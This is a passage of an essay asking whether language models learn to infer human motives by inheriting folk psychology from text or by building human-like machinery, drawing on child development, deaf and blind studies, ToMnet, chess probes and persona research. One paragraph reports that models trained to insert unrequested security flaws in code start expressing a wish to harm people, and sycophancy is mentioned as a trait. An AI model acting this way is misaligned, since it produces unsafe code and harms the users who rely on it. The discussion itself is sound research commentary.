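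Testimony may help to build the machinery in people too. The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith, whose view *Pragmatics and Theory of Mind across cultures* summarizes, hold that children come to understand minds through cultural learning driven by language. Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children*, found some support for this in brain scans of children fluent in American Sign Language. Twelve of the 33 children had first encountered the language late, by up to seven years. In older children, the brain's right temporoparietal junction normally responds more to stories about beliefs and desires than to other stories about people. In the late learners it was less selective, as it is in younger children. The sample is small, and the late learners did about as well as the others on questions about false beliefs.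 Still, the result suggests that early conversation does more than teach children the words they need to answer such questions.

A model could also compute motives in a way that no human does. It might compare Dana's exit with traces of a million similar scenes at once, weigh how each turned out, and derive a consistent set of beliefs and desires for her. This computation would be reusable and might handle new cases very well, but no human has enough memory to do it. If models work this way, they have learned machinery for reading motives, but that machinery isn't human-like.

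### Three test cases

A person blind from birth has to learn about color from other people. The National Eye Institute (2021) describes a view, dating back to John Locke, that such a person could learn that marigolds are "yellow" but would not understand color more deeply. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues tested how much can be worked out from language. They asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults how many colors each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. Both groups gave more colors to objects whose makers would want them colorful, such as a fairy-tale book, than to objects like an instruction manual. Their estimates correlated with other people's ratings of how useful color was to each object, at 0.82 for the blind participants and 0.84 for the sighted participants.

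The blind participants seem to have inferred their answers from the objects' purposes. One explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that "colors grab a kid's attention." Arbitrary facts were harder to pick up. In an earlier study that Hauptman and colleagues cite, only half of the blind participants said bananas are yellow, while every sighted participant did. So knowledge that comes entirely from testimony can take the form of a computation. Sighted people partly share this computation, but they can also consult their visual memories.

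The implementation probably differs more between sighted people and people born blind. When sighted people recall the color of a rose, they use brain regions also involved in seeing color, according to *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex*. In people born blind, the occipital lobe, which mainly handles vision in sighted people, responds to language, according to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*.

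Hauptman and colleagues put the same questions to a version of GPT-4 trained only on text. Its estimates correlated with those of individual blind participants at 0.5 on average, though its estimate of the number of colors of scrapbooking tape was far too high. They leave open whether it reasoned about the makers' intentions or drew on its memory of text. It justified its answer about instruction manuals by describing what "most I've seen" look like, though it had never seen one. It had inherited that phrasing from sighted writers, so the explanation tells us little about how it reached the number.

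Structural similarity to humans doesn't necessarily show human-like machinery either. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) found that models trained only on text arrange color terms in a way that partly matches human color perception. But simple counts of which words occur together were enough to produce some of that match.

Suppose an anthropologist has never visited a community and knows it only through informants. They tell her that a man left his brother's feast early because he had been shamed. She learns from this that leaving a feast early is a sign of shame there, and she can apply that premise to a feast nobody has described to her. She inherited the premise from her informants, but she already knew how to reason about other people's minds. A language model begins training without that ability, so whatever it uses to apply inherited premises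 must also come from training.

The anthropologist might also explain behavior one way and predict it another. Suppose her informants insist that nobody in the community acts out of envy, but their accounts of who damaged whose crops suggest otherwise. She could repeat their claim about envy and still predict the next quarrel correctly. A language model trained on both kinds of material could do the same. Its explanations would then be inherited while its predictions were based on something else, and we would learn little about one by testing the other.

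The last case is a network trained only on wordless records of actions, such as the positions of people and objects over many years. These records contain no explanations for it to inherit and no verbs like "slammed" that suggest a motive. The network might predict actions well without representing anyone's wants, as one network did in the experiment by Shah and colleagues.

Suppose, however, that researchers found a variable inside the silent network that stayed the same when an agent's path changed and guided predictions in new surroundings, as a goal would. The machinery explanation would then be right that prediction alone can produce a reusable computation. The researchers would still need an interpretive assumption to call the variable a goal, because the sign-reversed reading would fit the behavior equally well.

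The nearest human parallel comes from deaf adults in Nicaragua who never learned a shared language and communicate with their families through their own gestures. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four of them without relying on language. Each chose among plates of one, two and four cookies, then discovered the four cookies were fake. They then had to predict, for a small cash reward, which plate a newcomer would choose. A similar task used a matchbox containing a key. None of the four expected the newcomer to be fooled, although they had just been fooled themselves. All four did well on tasks about what another person can see.

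Among six people who had helped create Nicaraguan Sign Language, three passed the cookie task and one passed the matchbox task. Among eight Spanish speakers with little or no schooling, four passed the cookie task and three passed the matchbox task. The result is weak evidence against the idea that watching people is enough to learn about false beliefs. The group without a language had only four members, who also lacked a signing community and schooling, and many people in the comparison groups failed too.

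### What each explanation predicts

The most direct test of origin is to train a model on text without explanations. Researchers already run similar tests for grammar. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes filtered-corpus training, which compares two otherwise identical models. One is trained on the full text, and the other on the same text without any sentence that contains a chosen construction. Researchers then check whether the second model can still handle that construction. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports filtering out up to 5.6 billion tokens, so doing this at scale is now feasible. Hu and colleagues suggest trying this for theory of mind by training models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe".

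Explanations are harder to filter out than grammatical constructions. Deleting every sentence with "because" or "believe" would leave many motives in the text and remove many unrelated sentences. The comparison model should lose an equal amount of unrelated text, so that a difference between the models can't be due to the amount of training. Researchers would also have to test the models before post-training, or filter the post-training data too, because post-training could restore the missing assumptions.

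The other predictions mainly concern form and resemblance. A mistake shared by people and a model is weak evidence of human-like machinery if people have also described it in writing, since the model could have copied it. Mistakes that people make but don't describe are stronger evidence, though they too can leave traces in text. Researchers can test consistency by asking several questions about one scene, as Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) did in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. They can also estimate how much word statistics explain by comparing many models with people, as Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) did with 41 models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. The inheritance explanation doesn't specify form, so it needs two columns in the table.

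| | Inherited, stored as associations | Inherited, used in a computation | Human-like machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | Mistakes people often write down, plus mistakes caused by word frequency that people don't make | Mistakes that follow from the folk psychology in the text, even in new cases | Mistakes people make, including ones they rarely describe |
| Novel situations | Accuracy falls quickly as a case departs from familiar text | Accuracy holds where the written premises apply | Accuracy holds and fails roughly where people's does |
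| Consistency across tasks | Answers about what someone saw, believes and will do often conflict | Answers fit together if they draw on the same premises | Answers are about as consistent as people's |
| Internal structure | No common representation of a belief or goal across differently worded stories | Reusable representations of beliefs and goals, in any arrangement that works | Reusable representations, combined roughly as people combine them |
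| Training with explanations removed | The model mostly stops attributing motives correctly | The computation lacks its premises, though the model may still predict actions | Most of the ability survives, perhaps without the words to express it |

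## The argument that text supplies the assumptions

The argument for the inheritance explanation has four steps:

- People constantly write down why other people act.
- Their explanations contain interpretive assumptions.
- A model that learns to predict these explanations absorbs the assumptions.
- The absorbed assumptions are enough to explain the model's judgments about motives.

An explanation can rely on an assumption without stating it. In *The Narrative Practice Hypothesis*, the philosopher Daniel Hutto gives the example of a man who left a party because he believed the host had insulted him. The explanation mentions no desire, but it makes sense only if the man cared more about avoiding insults than about what the party offered. A model that predicts thousands of sentences like this could learn to predict that people will give up a pleasant evening over an insult, even if no sentence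 states this.

### Kasparov and the Monopoly money

Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behavior alone can't reveal motives, makes this argument in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*. He answers Stuart Russell's objection about Garry Kasparov's win against Deep Blue by pointing to the context. Kasparov was the world champion, playing in public for $700,000. If Kasparov were playing his young daughter in private for 700,000 Monopoly dollars, Armstrong is fairly sure he would hold back, as Armstrong did with his own daughter.

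A weak move can therefore be a mistake or a kindness, depending on the game. To tell which, an observer has to know that people value US dollars but not Monopoly dollars, though both are colorful pieces of paper. Armstrong argues that language models have absorbed this kind of knowledge from human text, and that we can get it by asking them.

He tried this with GPT-3, a 2020 model that much stronger ones have since replaced. In one prompt, Kasparov plays Deep Blue for $700,000 and moves his queen to d3, when d4 would have been better. In the other, he makes the same move against his young daughter, whom he is trying to encourage to play. The question in both prompts is whether he really wants to win. GPT-3's answer about the Deep Blue game was that he definitely did, and it mentioned his passion for chess, the money and the prestige. Its less certain answer about the game with his daughter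 was that he probably cared more about her enjoying chess than about winning.

Armstrong also described someone who went red in the face and shouted insults at some people, and asked whether this person wanted to help them. GPT-3 answered no, since shouting insults is usually a sign of anger or frustration. When he asked whether the person might want to help in any context, it suggested that the others had done something wrong and the insults were meant to make them aware of it.

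These answers show that GPT-3 could read the same bad move differently in different contexts, but they are weaker evidence of where it got its premises. The prompt about the daughter includes much of the answer, because it states that Kasparov was trying to encourage her. The match with Deep Blue is famous, so GPT-3 may have drawn on what people wrote about it. A stricter test would use an unknown player, leave out the encouragement, and change only the stakes, from real dollars to Monopoly dollars. If the answer still changed sensibly, the model itself would have had to supply the premise about money.

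Armstrong adds two caveats. The first is about grounding, the connection between words and the things they stand for. A machine may write well about "human flourishing" without meaning what we mean by it. The second is about extrapolation, because nobody has a definition of "human" or "flourishing" that covers every future situation. The machine would have to extend these concepts as people would.

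One commenter doubted that either problem would be hard, because text reflects the world it describes. For example, people write "dogs are mammals" more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. A reply pointed out that a system with goals stated in words can make them easier to reach by letting the meanings of those words shift. Both caveats concern what a machine does with a judgment about motives, so they don't affect the argument about where the judgment comes from.

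### What human feedback adds

Another reader's comment is more of a problem for that argument. This reader got the same results as Armstrong from text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback. The original model, davinci, which had only been pretrained, produced "a huge range of creative but unhelpful" outputs. If the assumptions came from text, it is unclear why the model trained only on text did so badly.

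The feedback may have taught the model the assumptions, or pretraining may have taught them and the feedback taught the model to answer questions. A pretrained model continues a document, so it might follow a question about Kasparov with more questions or chess commentary rather than an answer. The reader's observation fits both possibilities.

*Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (van Dijk, 2025) reports tests of four models that had only been pretrained and seven that had also been instruction-tuned, using stories about things such as false beliefs, white lies and sarcasm. The pretrained models mostly failed, even though the researchers turned many of the questions into sentences for them to complete. The tuned GPT models often did better than children aged seven to ten. The researchers suggest that tuning rewards cooperative communication, which takes the other person and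 the context into account. But most of the tuned models had no pretrained counterpart in the study, so other differences between the models could explain part of the gap.

Rivière and colleagues avoided this difficulty by following the same families of models through training. The larger models did better than chance on false-belief tasks before any post-training, but only late in pretraining. Post-training helped most when the character had a false belief and the text gave no hint of it, such as the word "thinks". So predicting text teaches models something about beliefs, and post-training adds to it. It is less clear whether the same is true of assumptions about what people want, because false-belief tasks usually make the character's wants obvious.

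### Language and belief in children

The language exposure hypothesis holds that people learn about other minds partly from language. If that is true, it is more plausible that a model could do so too. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) list several things from which children could learn about beliefs: verbs such as "know" and "believe", the structure of conversation, and sentences such as "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies."

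In *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, de Villiers and de Villiers (2025) are most interested in the grammar of that sentence. The sentence can be true even if Fred stayed at home, because the clause after "thought that", called a sentential complement, describes what Mary believes. Young children find complements hard. When three-year-olds hear that a woman said she had found her slipper, but that it was really a mouse, they consistently answer "mouse" when asked what she said she had found. They make this mistake even though the story states the answer and they don't have to infer what she believed.

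De Villiers and de Villiers tested 258 children from subsidized preschools in Texas and Florida at the start and end of a school year, when their average ages were about four and a half and just over five. At the start, vocabulary, understanding of complements and the ability to hold back an obvious response all helped predict how well the children reasoned about false beliefs. By the end, understanding of complements was the main direct predictor. This is a correlation, but in a training study, Mandarin-speaking children who practiced complements with verbs like "say" got better at false-belief tasks. In Cantonese, however, complements don't seem to be a prerequisite. In an analysis of 18 studies that compared complements with general language ability, ten favored general language ability.

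Deaf children offer a kind of natural experiment, since most have hearing parents who don't know a sign language when the child is born. Schick, Villiers and Hoffmeister (2007), in *Language and theory of mind*, tested 176 deaf children aged about four to eight. Those with hearing parents were significantly delayed in understanding false beliefs and what other people know. De Villiers and de Villiers report that such delays appear even on tests that use very little language, so difficulty following the story can't fully explain them. In one study, deaf children who were behind in understanding false beliefs did as well as hearing children in games of deception.

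Richardson and colleagues also collected test scores alongside their brain scans, and these are more mixed. On questions about a story in American Sign Language, children who had learned the language late answered 75% correctly, compared with 83% for those who had signed from birth. On a version with very little language, the groups did about equally well. The gap on the signed story was widest for moral questions, where late learners scored 70% and children who had signed from birth scored 91%. That is suggestive, because moral judgments often depend on what someone meant to do, but the study had only 12 late learners, and the differences between types of question were not statistically reliable.

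Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas studied deaf people in Nicaragua for *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009). The adults had helped create Nicaraguan Sign Language as children and used an early form with few signs for mental states. The younger signers had learned a richer form. Participants described short videos meant to bring out words such as "think" and "know", and they chose the last picture of a story. In the story described by Scientific American, two boys hide a toy under a bed, one leaves the room, and the other moves the toy. Participants chose between a picture of the first boy looking under the bed and one of him looking in the new place.

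According to Tager-Flusberg's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* (2011), the only participants who passed were younger signers who used mental-state vocabulary. Two years later, many of the older signers had learned such vocabulary from the younger ones and could pass too. They already had at least 25 years of social experience before that, so the new vocabulary is a plausible cause of their improvement. But five of the six first-generation signers tested by Gagne and Coppola had taken the same kind of test about ten years earlier, and they did no better the second time.

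Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?*, thinks researchers have put too much weight on false-belief tests. Deaf people who have never learned a shared language get the other person's attention before they gesture, use a small set of stable gestures, and repeat or change a gesture when it isn't understood. Begby argues that they couldn't do this without keeping track of what the other person knows. Those who communicate this way but fail a false-belief test may lack something narrower than an understanding of minds.

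For language models, this makes it more likely that language can teach a learner to represent beliefs, but it is much weaker evidence that language supplies assumptions about motives. In a study of 91 Australian children that de Villiers and de Villiers describe, mothers who talked more about mental states had children who understood beliefs better, but only insofar as the children had mastered complements. Talk about minds seems to have helped by giving the children a tool for reasoning, which is closer to building machinery than to passing on assumptions.

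Trott and colleagues used GPT-3 to test how much of the human ability to reason about beliefs could come from language alone. They wrote 192 short passages in which someone moves an object, and asked GPT-3 and several hundred people to complete a sentence about where the owner thinks it is or goes to get it. GPT-3 was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for the people who remained after the researchers excluded nearly half, mostly for failing attention checks. Whether the owner knew about the move also affected people's answers in ways that GPT-3's probabilities didn't account for. The researchers concluded that exposure to language may explain part of the human ability. However, this version of GPT-3 had also been trained to follow instructions, so its results don't isolate the effect of exposure.

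### Learning reasons from stories

Hutto's theory comes closer to what the inheritance explanation needs, because it is about reasons. He points out that a child can attribute beliefs with a simple rule, such as that people believe what they sincerely say. But the child can't use this rule to explain why people do things. To understand that a man eats yoghurt for breakfast because he believes it will make him healthy, the child also has to understand that he wants to be healthy, and that the belief and the desire together give him a reason to eat it. False-belief tasks don't test whether a child understands this.

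According to Daniel Hutto's narrative practice hypothesis, children learn how beliefs and desires combine, and how to make allowances for a person's character and circumstances, by hearing and discussing stories about people who act for reasons. If this is right, a language model has plenty of material to learn from, since its training text contains far more stories than any child will hear.

But Hutto assumes that children already have a practical grasp of belief and desire when they start learning from stories, and a language model begins pretraining without one. The hypothesis is also contested. *Narratives, culture, and folk psychology* (2016) concludes that storytelling about minds is associated with cultural differences in how children come to understand false beliefs, but doesn't seem to play the key role. It gives that role to conceptual change and learning words for mental states,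 although it finds Hutto's account better at explaining how people deal with the ambiguities of everyday life. Andrews argues in *Telling Stories Without Words* that explaining behavior doesn't require language.

### Models as cultural technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make the broadest version of the argument from text in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They see a large model as a technology that lets people use what others have learned, like writing, print or a library catalog, and think it is a mistake to see it as an intelligent agent. A model also reorganizes that information, much as a market price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know while leaving out most of the detail. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants, along with the people who rated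 the model's outputs. Cosma Shalizi (2025), a co-author of the article, describes language models elsewhere as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval."

On this view, a chatbot that explains why Dana slammed the door is passing on a summary of what people have written about similar scenes. Gopnik, who shares this view, also holds that children come to understand minds by testing and revising hypotheses. Farrell and colleagues argue that people learn by perceiving a changing world, acting on it and revising their ideas about it, while cultural technologies spread the results. A child who guesses wrongly why her brother is crying will often discover her mistake when she tries to comfort him, whereas pretraining corrects a model only against the next token in the text.

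The view is a plausible explanation of where a model's assumptions about motives come from, but it explains much less about what form they take in the model. Farrell and colleagues do make one relevant prediction, that models should do best in common situations and worst in rare or entirely new ones, because training rewards them for being right on average. If a model's judgments about motives held up in unfamiliar situations, the model would still be a cultural technology in their sense, but "retrieval" would be a poor description of how it worked.

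### What writers leave out

People may not constantly write down why others act. Hutto thinks they seldom need reasons in daily life, because they know what to expect from roles and rules. They look for reasons when somebody does something odd. A local reporter will explain why a bride walked out of her wedding, but not why the guests sat through the ceremony. Written explanations therefore cover a skewed sample of human behavior. Writers also leave out whatever they expect readers to know already, which includes many of the assumptions people use to interpret behavior.

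A commenter on Armstrong's essay, apparently one of his co-authors, objected that text of the form "person did X, therefore their goal must be Y" is rare, and often wrong or incomplete because goals are harder to describe than behavior. Hutto similarly thinks that outsiders' guesses about someone's reasons are often wrong, especially when an explanation is most needed, and that the best way to find out is to ask the person. A model that learned from outsiders' guesses would learn their mistakes too.

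One reply is that different texts leave out different things. A novel won't explain that people dislike insults, but a children's book or a guide to manners might. Armstrong can also reply that his claim covered assumptions both "implicit and explicit." An unstated assumption still affects what characters do next and how others respond, so a model can pick it up by predicting the rest of the story. This is probably right, but it weakens the inheritance explanation, because the model is then learning from descriptions of behavior as well as from explanations, and the machinery explanation relies on those descriptions.

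### Applying an explanation to a new case

Even a complete set of assumptions would not apply itself. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 often handled such stories correctly. But when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent in 2023, GPT-3.5 still expected her to believe the label. Its training text must have made clear many times over that people can see through transparent things. The model had both pieces of knowledge and failed to put them together. (Tests of how far word statistics can carry a model come later.)

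A defender of inheritance can accept this, since training could also have produced some way of combining premises, which worked badly in GPT-3.5 and may work better in later models. But then the absorbed assumptions alone don't explain the model's judgments, so the last step of the argument fails as stated. Armstrong doesn't need that step, because he wants to show that a model can get from a description of behavior to a description of goals, whether it uses only the premises or also some learned process.

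### Goals before language

Infants know something about motives before anyone can explain motives to them. De Villiers and de Villiers report that children are sensitive to other people's goals in their first year and distinguish intentional from unintentional actions. By about 18 months they understand that other people may want different things than they do. The evidence that infants also understand false beliefs is weaker, because many laboratories have failed to replicate the findings. So the evidence that people learn about other minds from language is strongest for beliefs and weakest for goals and desires, which are the harder part of explaining Dana's exit.

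This counts against the view that people get all of folk psychology from language, which neither Hutto nor de Villiers and de Villiers hold. It counts much less against the inheritance explanation, which is a claim about models. The people who write the text were once infants with a sense of what others wanted, and their writing reflects it. A model could learn from their novels and court reports that people generally try to get what they want, even if none of the writers learned it from a book.

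## The argument that predicting people requires modeling their minds

What people write depends on what they want and believe, so a program that works out a writer's wants and beliefs should predict the writing better. Training rewards better prediction, so it should tend to produce such a program. Under the machinery explanation, the program will also read people roughly as people read one another. The evidence for the first two claims is fairly good, at least in simple cases, but the third is much harder to defend.

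The argument applies even when people don't explain their motives. A customer who wants a refund writes a different letter from one who wants an apology, even if neither says so.

### How a writer's goal helps with the next word

Suppose half of Dana's colleagues want to defend her and half want to complain about her. Each writes an email containing either "Dana was right" or "Dana was rude". Defenders write "right" 90% of the time, and critics write "rude" 90% of the time. A model that can't tell the two groups apart gives each word a probability of 50%, and its average penalty is 0.69.

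Now suppose an email has already mentioned that Dana spent two years on the project. Of the defenders, 80% mention this, compared with 20% of the critics. By Bayes' rule, the writer is a defender with a probability of 80%, so

*P*(right) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The average penalty on such emails falls to 0.57. It would fall to 0.33 if the model could identify the writer's side with certainty.

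With one clue, the model doesn't have to infer a goal, because it could get the same penalty by learning that "right" follows the remark about the two years 74% of the time. Inferring the goal lowers the penalty when there are several clues. Five independent clues of the same strength make it almost certain that the writer is a defender, so the probability of "right" is 90%. A model that linked each clue directly to the word and multiplied the odds would arrive at 99.5%. It would then incur a large penalty whenever a defender wrote "rude", and its average penalty would be 0.53 instead of 0.33.

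A model can also reuse its estimate of the writer's side, which helps predict both whether the email will mention Dana's temper and whether it will end warmly. Without that estimate, the model needs a separate link from every clue to every word that depends on the writer's side. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) uses a similar statistical structure, in which each document has a latent context that changes the probabilities of its words.

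But the arithmetic doesn't require this variable to be a goal. If Dana's friends defend her and everyone else complains, a model that tracked friendship would predict the emails just as well.

### Andreas's case for models of writers

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) writes that a person with certain beliefs and desires forms an intention to communicate something, then puts it into words. A language model receives only the words. Andreas claims that models sometimes infer rough, partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations shape what the models write.

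Andreas illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. The first kind believed one set of statements, the second believed a different set, and the third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles that were not labeled by author. A probe of the network's activity at the fifth token of an article identified the kind of author 98% of the time. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first kind of author, 89% of its output was consistent with that author's beliefs. The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, since it could write as any of the three.

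As evidence from real text, Andreas cites a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit in the network came to track whether a review was favorable. It predicted with 92% accuracy whether film reviewers had given high or low ratings, although the network's training data included no ratings. When the researchers fixed the unit at a high or low value, the network produced favorable or unfavorable reviews. However, reviewers make their attitudes fairly plain, so the unit may have summarized the wording so far without representing anything about the writer.

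The evidence about desires is weaker. Andreas cites a test of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. Models answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, and 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, the figure fell below 20%. The models may have inferred what the supposed writer wanted, or may only have given answers typical of that kind of document.

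Andreas acknowledges that the experiments show only narrow slices of belief and intention, and that systems that learn hidden variables without labels often learn the wrong ones. A version of GPT-3 wrote about someone who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then added that she always used to make it for them. Andreas also denies that his claims make language models human-like in any general sense, so he supports the argument only up to its last step.

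In the same year, a writer known as janus published "Simulators", an essay that separates a model from the characters it writes. The essay argues that one predictive model can write characters with opposite goals without having those goals itself, just as the laws of physics govern both people and rocks without resembling either. It calls models simulators because they learn how text tends to develop and continue it one step at a time. As a commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors not Imitators* (2023) pointed out, janus did not mean that models predict people by simulating them in detail. The essay's account could therefore hold whether theory-theory, simulation theory or neither describes how models predict people.

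### A network that saw only behavior

Ordinary text mixes behavior with explanations of it, so language models trained on it can't show what a network would learn from predicting behavior alone. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network only on behavior. The network, ToMnet, processed records of artificial agents moving around small grids with walls and colored objects, and predicted what each agent would do next. One part summarized an agent's past episodes, another summarized the current episode, and a third combined the two summaries into a prediction.

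In one experiment, each agent had its own rewards for four objects, and the ToMnet was never given those rewards. The network's summaries of agents that preferred the same object were close together when plotted, even if the network had only learned to predict the next move. The ToMnet could also predict from one episode whether an agent would travel a long way for its favorite object or take the nearest one.

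The researchers then staged a version of the false-belief task. An agent that could see only the 5×5 area around it passed its favorite object on the way to a place it had to visit first. While it was there, the objects sometimes swapped positions. An agent that saw the swap became much less likely to turn back, but one too far away to see it headed for the old location. The ToMnet received the whole grid as input, yet it predicted that agents that missed the swap would act on outdated information. It did this for 40 agents not in its training data, and its predictions followed much the same pattern when its training included no swaps.

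A simpler explanation for the success without swaps is that the ToMnet had learned only that agents respond to nearby objects and ignore distant ones. A network that had learned only this would make similar predictions without representing beliefs. The ToMnet also didn't distinguish sharply between changes inside and outside an agent's view, and predicted that unseen changes would have some effect. But a fixed rule about distance can't explain how it handled a group of agents that could see different distances, which it had to infer from each agent's past behavior.

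The ToMnet learned from behavior to make predictions that fit agents' false beliefs. To report those beliefs, it needed further training on examples labeled with them, so the researchers had to supply the concept of a belief. According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), the original ToMnet needed a lot of training data. One successor, ToMnet+, also inferred social ties between agents and predicted their intended destinations with over 80% accuracy.

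### A chess model that estimates skill

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used a setup closer to that of ordinary language models. He trained two small models to predict the next character in 16 million human chess games, written as lists of moves, without giving them the rules. The larger model still made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and probes of its internal activity identified what was on each square with 99.6% accuracy.

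Strong and weak players choose different moves, so a model can predict moves better if it estimates the players' skill. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players with ratings below 1550 from those above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe of an untrained network. He then took the model's average activity in 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted its average in 2,000 games between weak ones. The result is a list of numbers, called a skill vector, that he could add to the model's activity or subtract from it during play.

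| Games against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal start | 69.6% won | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Start after 20 random moves | 16.7% won | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The second row is more revealing. Karvonen suggests that the model plays badly after 20 senseless moves because it predicts the moves of weak players. Adding the skill vector partly corrects this. The model could already play better chess, but its estimate of the players' skill limited how well it played. Karvonen's interventions on the model's internal board were less precise, and deleting one pawn also made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

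In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, skill belongs to the planner, because it determines how well players turn their wish to win into moves. Representing the wish itself would help the model's predictions much less, because nearly everyone in the data presumably wants to win, so the wish doesn't distinguish one game from another. Training to predict favors keeping track of what varies between people. A premise that holds for almost everyone, such as "people mostly choose what they want", may affect every prediction without becoming a separate variable that researchers could find.

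### Personas in large language models

Researchers have since found comparable vectors in much larger models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes 2025 work by Chen and colleagues on "persona vectors" for traits such as sycophancy, which bring out the trait when added to a model's activity. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines 17 points in the pretraining of the open model OLMo-3 7B and reports that such vectors emerged early and remained stable. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), probes for emotion worked as well on models that had only been pretrained as on instruction-tuned ones. Post-training therefore doesn't seem to create these representations.

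Modeling a speaker may help predict their text because people are fairly consistent. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and notes that inferring it can make the speaker's text easier to predict. Anthropic built on this idea in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). In its account, pretraining teaches a model to write as many different characters, and post-training makes one kind of character, the Assistant, much more probable. In Anthropic's example story, Linda, who doesn't know that her former colleague David wants a certain job, asks him to recommend her for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without post-training continued the story by having David write her a lukewarm reference. Anthropic argues that a model can't write this without modeling what both characters want and believe.

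One continuation is weak evidence, because rivalry over a job is a common plot. Results on how training generalizes are stronger evidence. Models trained to put security flaws in code when nobody asked for them may also start to express a wish to harm people. Anthropic explains that someone who adds such flaws is more likely to wish people harm, so the training makes malicious characters more probable. Training on the same code does not have this effect when the prompts ask for insecure code. A simple association between bad code and malice would not predict this difference. People make a similar distinction when they judge whether someone meant harm. The result suggests that the models infer character, but it does not show where they learned to do so, because they had already read many human judgments of this kind.

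Anthropic also warns that representations carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Its account doesn't easily explain mistakes few people would make, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Anthropic compares the model to an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water and so can't write a character who does. That may be right, but it makes the account hard to refute, because limited ability could explain almost any behavior that isn't human-like.

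### Predicting a person and being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, accepts much of the argument so far but rejects its conclusion. He cites OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's remark that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow. However, Yudkowsky thinks predicting a person is a different and harder task than being one. Anyone can make up a nonsense word like "mongo", but a predictor would have to know the person extraordinarily well to give that word a 20% probability before they say it.

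The predictor also needn't resemble what it predicts. A person can predict how a flint will chip without behaving like a flint, and an actress who knows exactly which mistakes someone would make can play that person without being prone to those mistakes. Similarly, a model could predict when Dana will slam a door without having anything that works like a temper. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if models came to think like people.

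Several commenters objected to the comparison of difficulty. One pointed out that brains also predict, since they work partly to reduce errors about what the senses will detect next, and that perfectly predicting the signals from a human eye would be as hard as perfectly predicting text. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* makes a related comparison by matching terms from janus's essay with terms from the theory that brains work by prediction. Yudkowsky replied to the commenters that he was answering people who think a system trained on human text can't exceed human ability. His essay succeeds against that view, but it does less to show that models think differently from people, because a harder task doesn't always require a different method. Even if brains and language models both learn by prediction, that only means they share a problem, and the machinery explanation needs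 them to share representations and steps.

The comparison with flint also has a weakness. If simulation theory is right, people predict one another by using their own decision-making, which they have in common. A language model starts without it, but human decision-making produced the text, so a good enough copy of that process would predict the text well. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors not Imitators* similarly argues that a predictor can work without simulating, but must contain more of the original structure as its predictions become more detailed. This may be true of near-perfect prediction, but real models are far from perfect, and many methods can produce rough predictions.

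In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that draw almost identical pictures but work differently inside. Some had evolved over many generations as people picked the images they liked, and others had learned to reproduce the finished image through standard training. Changing a single parameter in the evolved networks could have a sensible effect, such as opening a skull's mouth, while similar changes in the others tended to distort the picture in disorderly ways. A network that draws one picture is very different from a language model, and Karvonen's chess models learned fairly orderly representations through standard training. Still, the comparison shows that good output is poor evidence of a well-organized process, let alone a human one.

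### Whether a text predictor can learn causes

The philosopher Justin Tiehen thinks the argument fails before the question of resemblance arises. His *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between knowing what tends to occur together and knowing what would happen if someone intervened. In church records from Murcia, Spain, between 1600 and 1836, the probability of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the local church had prayed for rain in the previous month. Prayer may bring rain, or people may pray because of droughts, which tend to end in rain. The correlation fits both hypotheses, but praying would help only under the first. Pearl holds that no amount of such data can decide between them without causal assumptions from outside the data. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about motives has a similar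 form.

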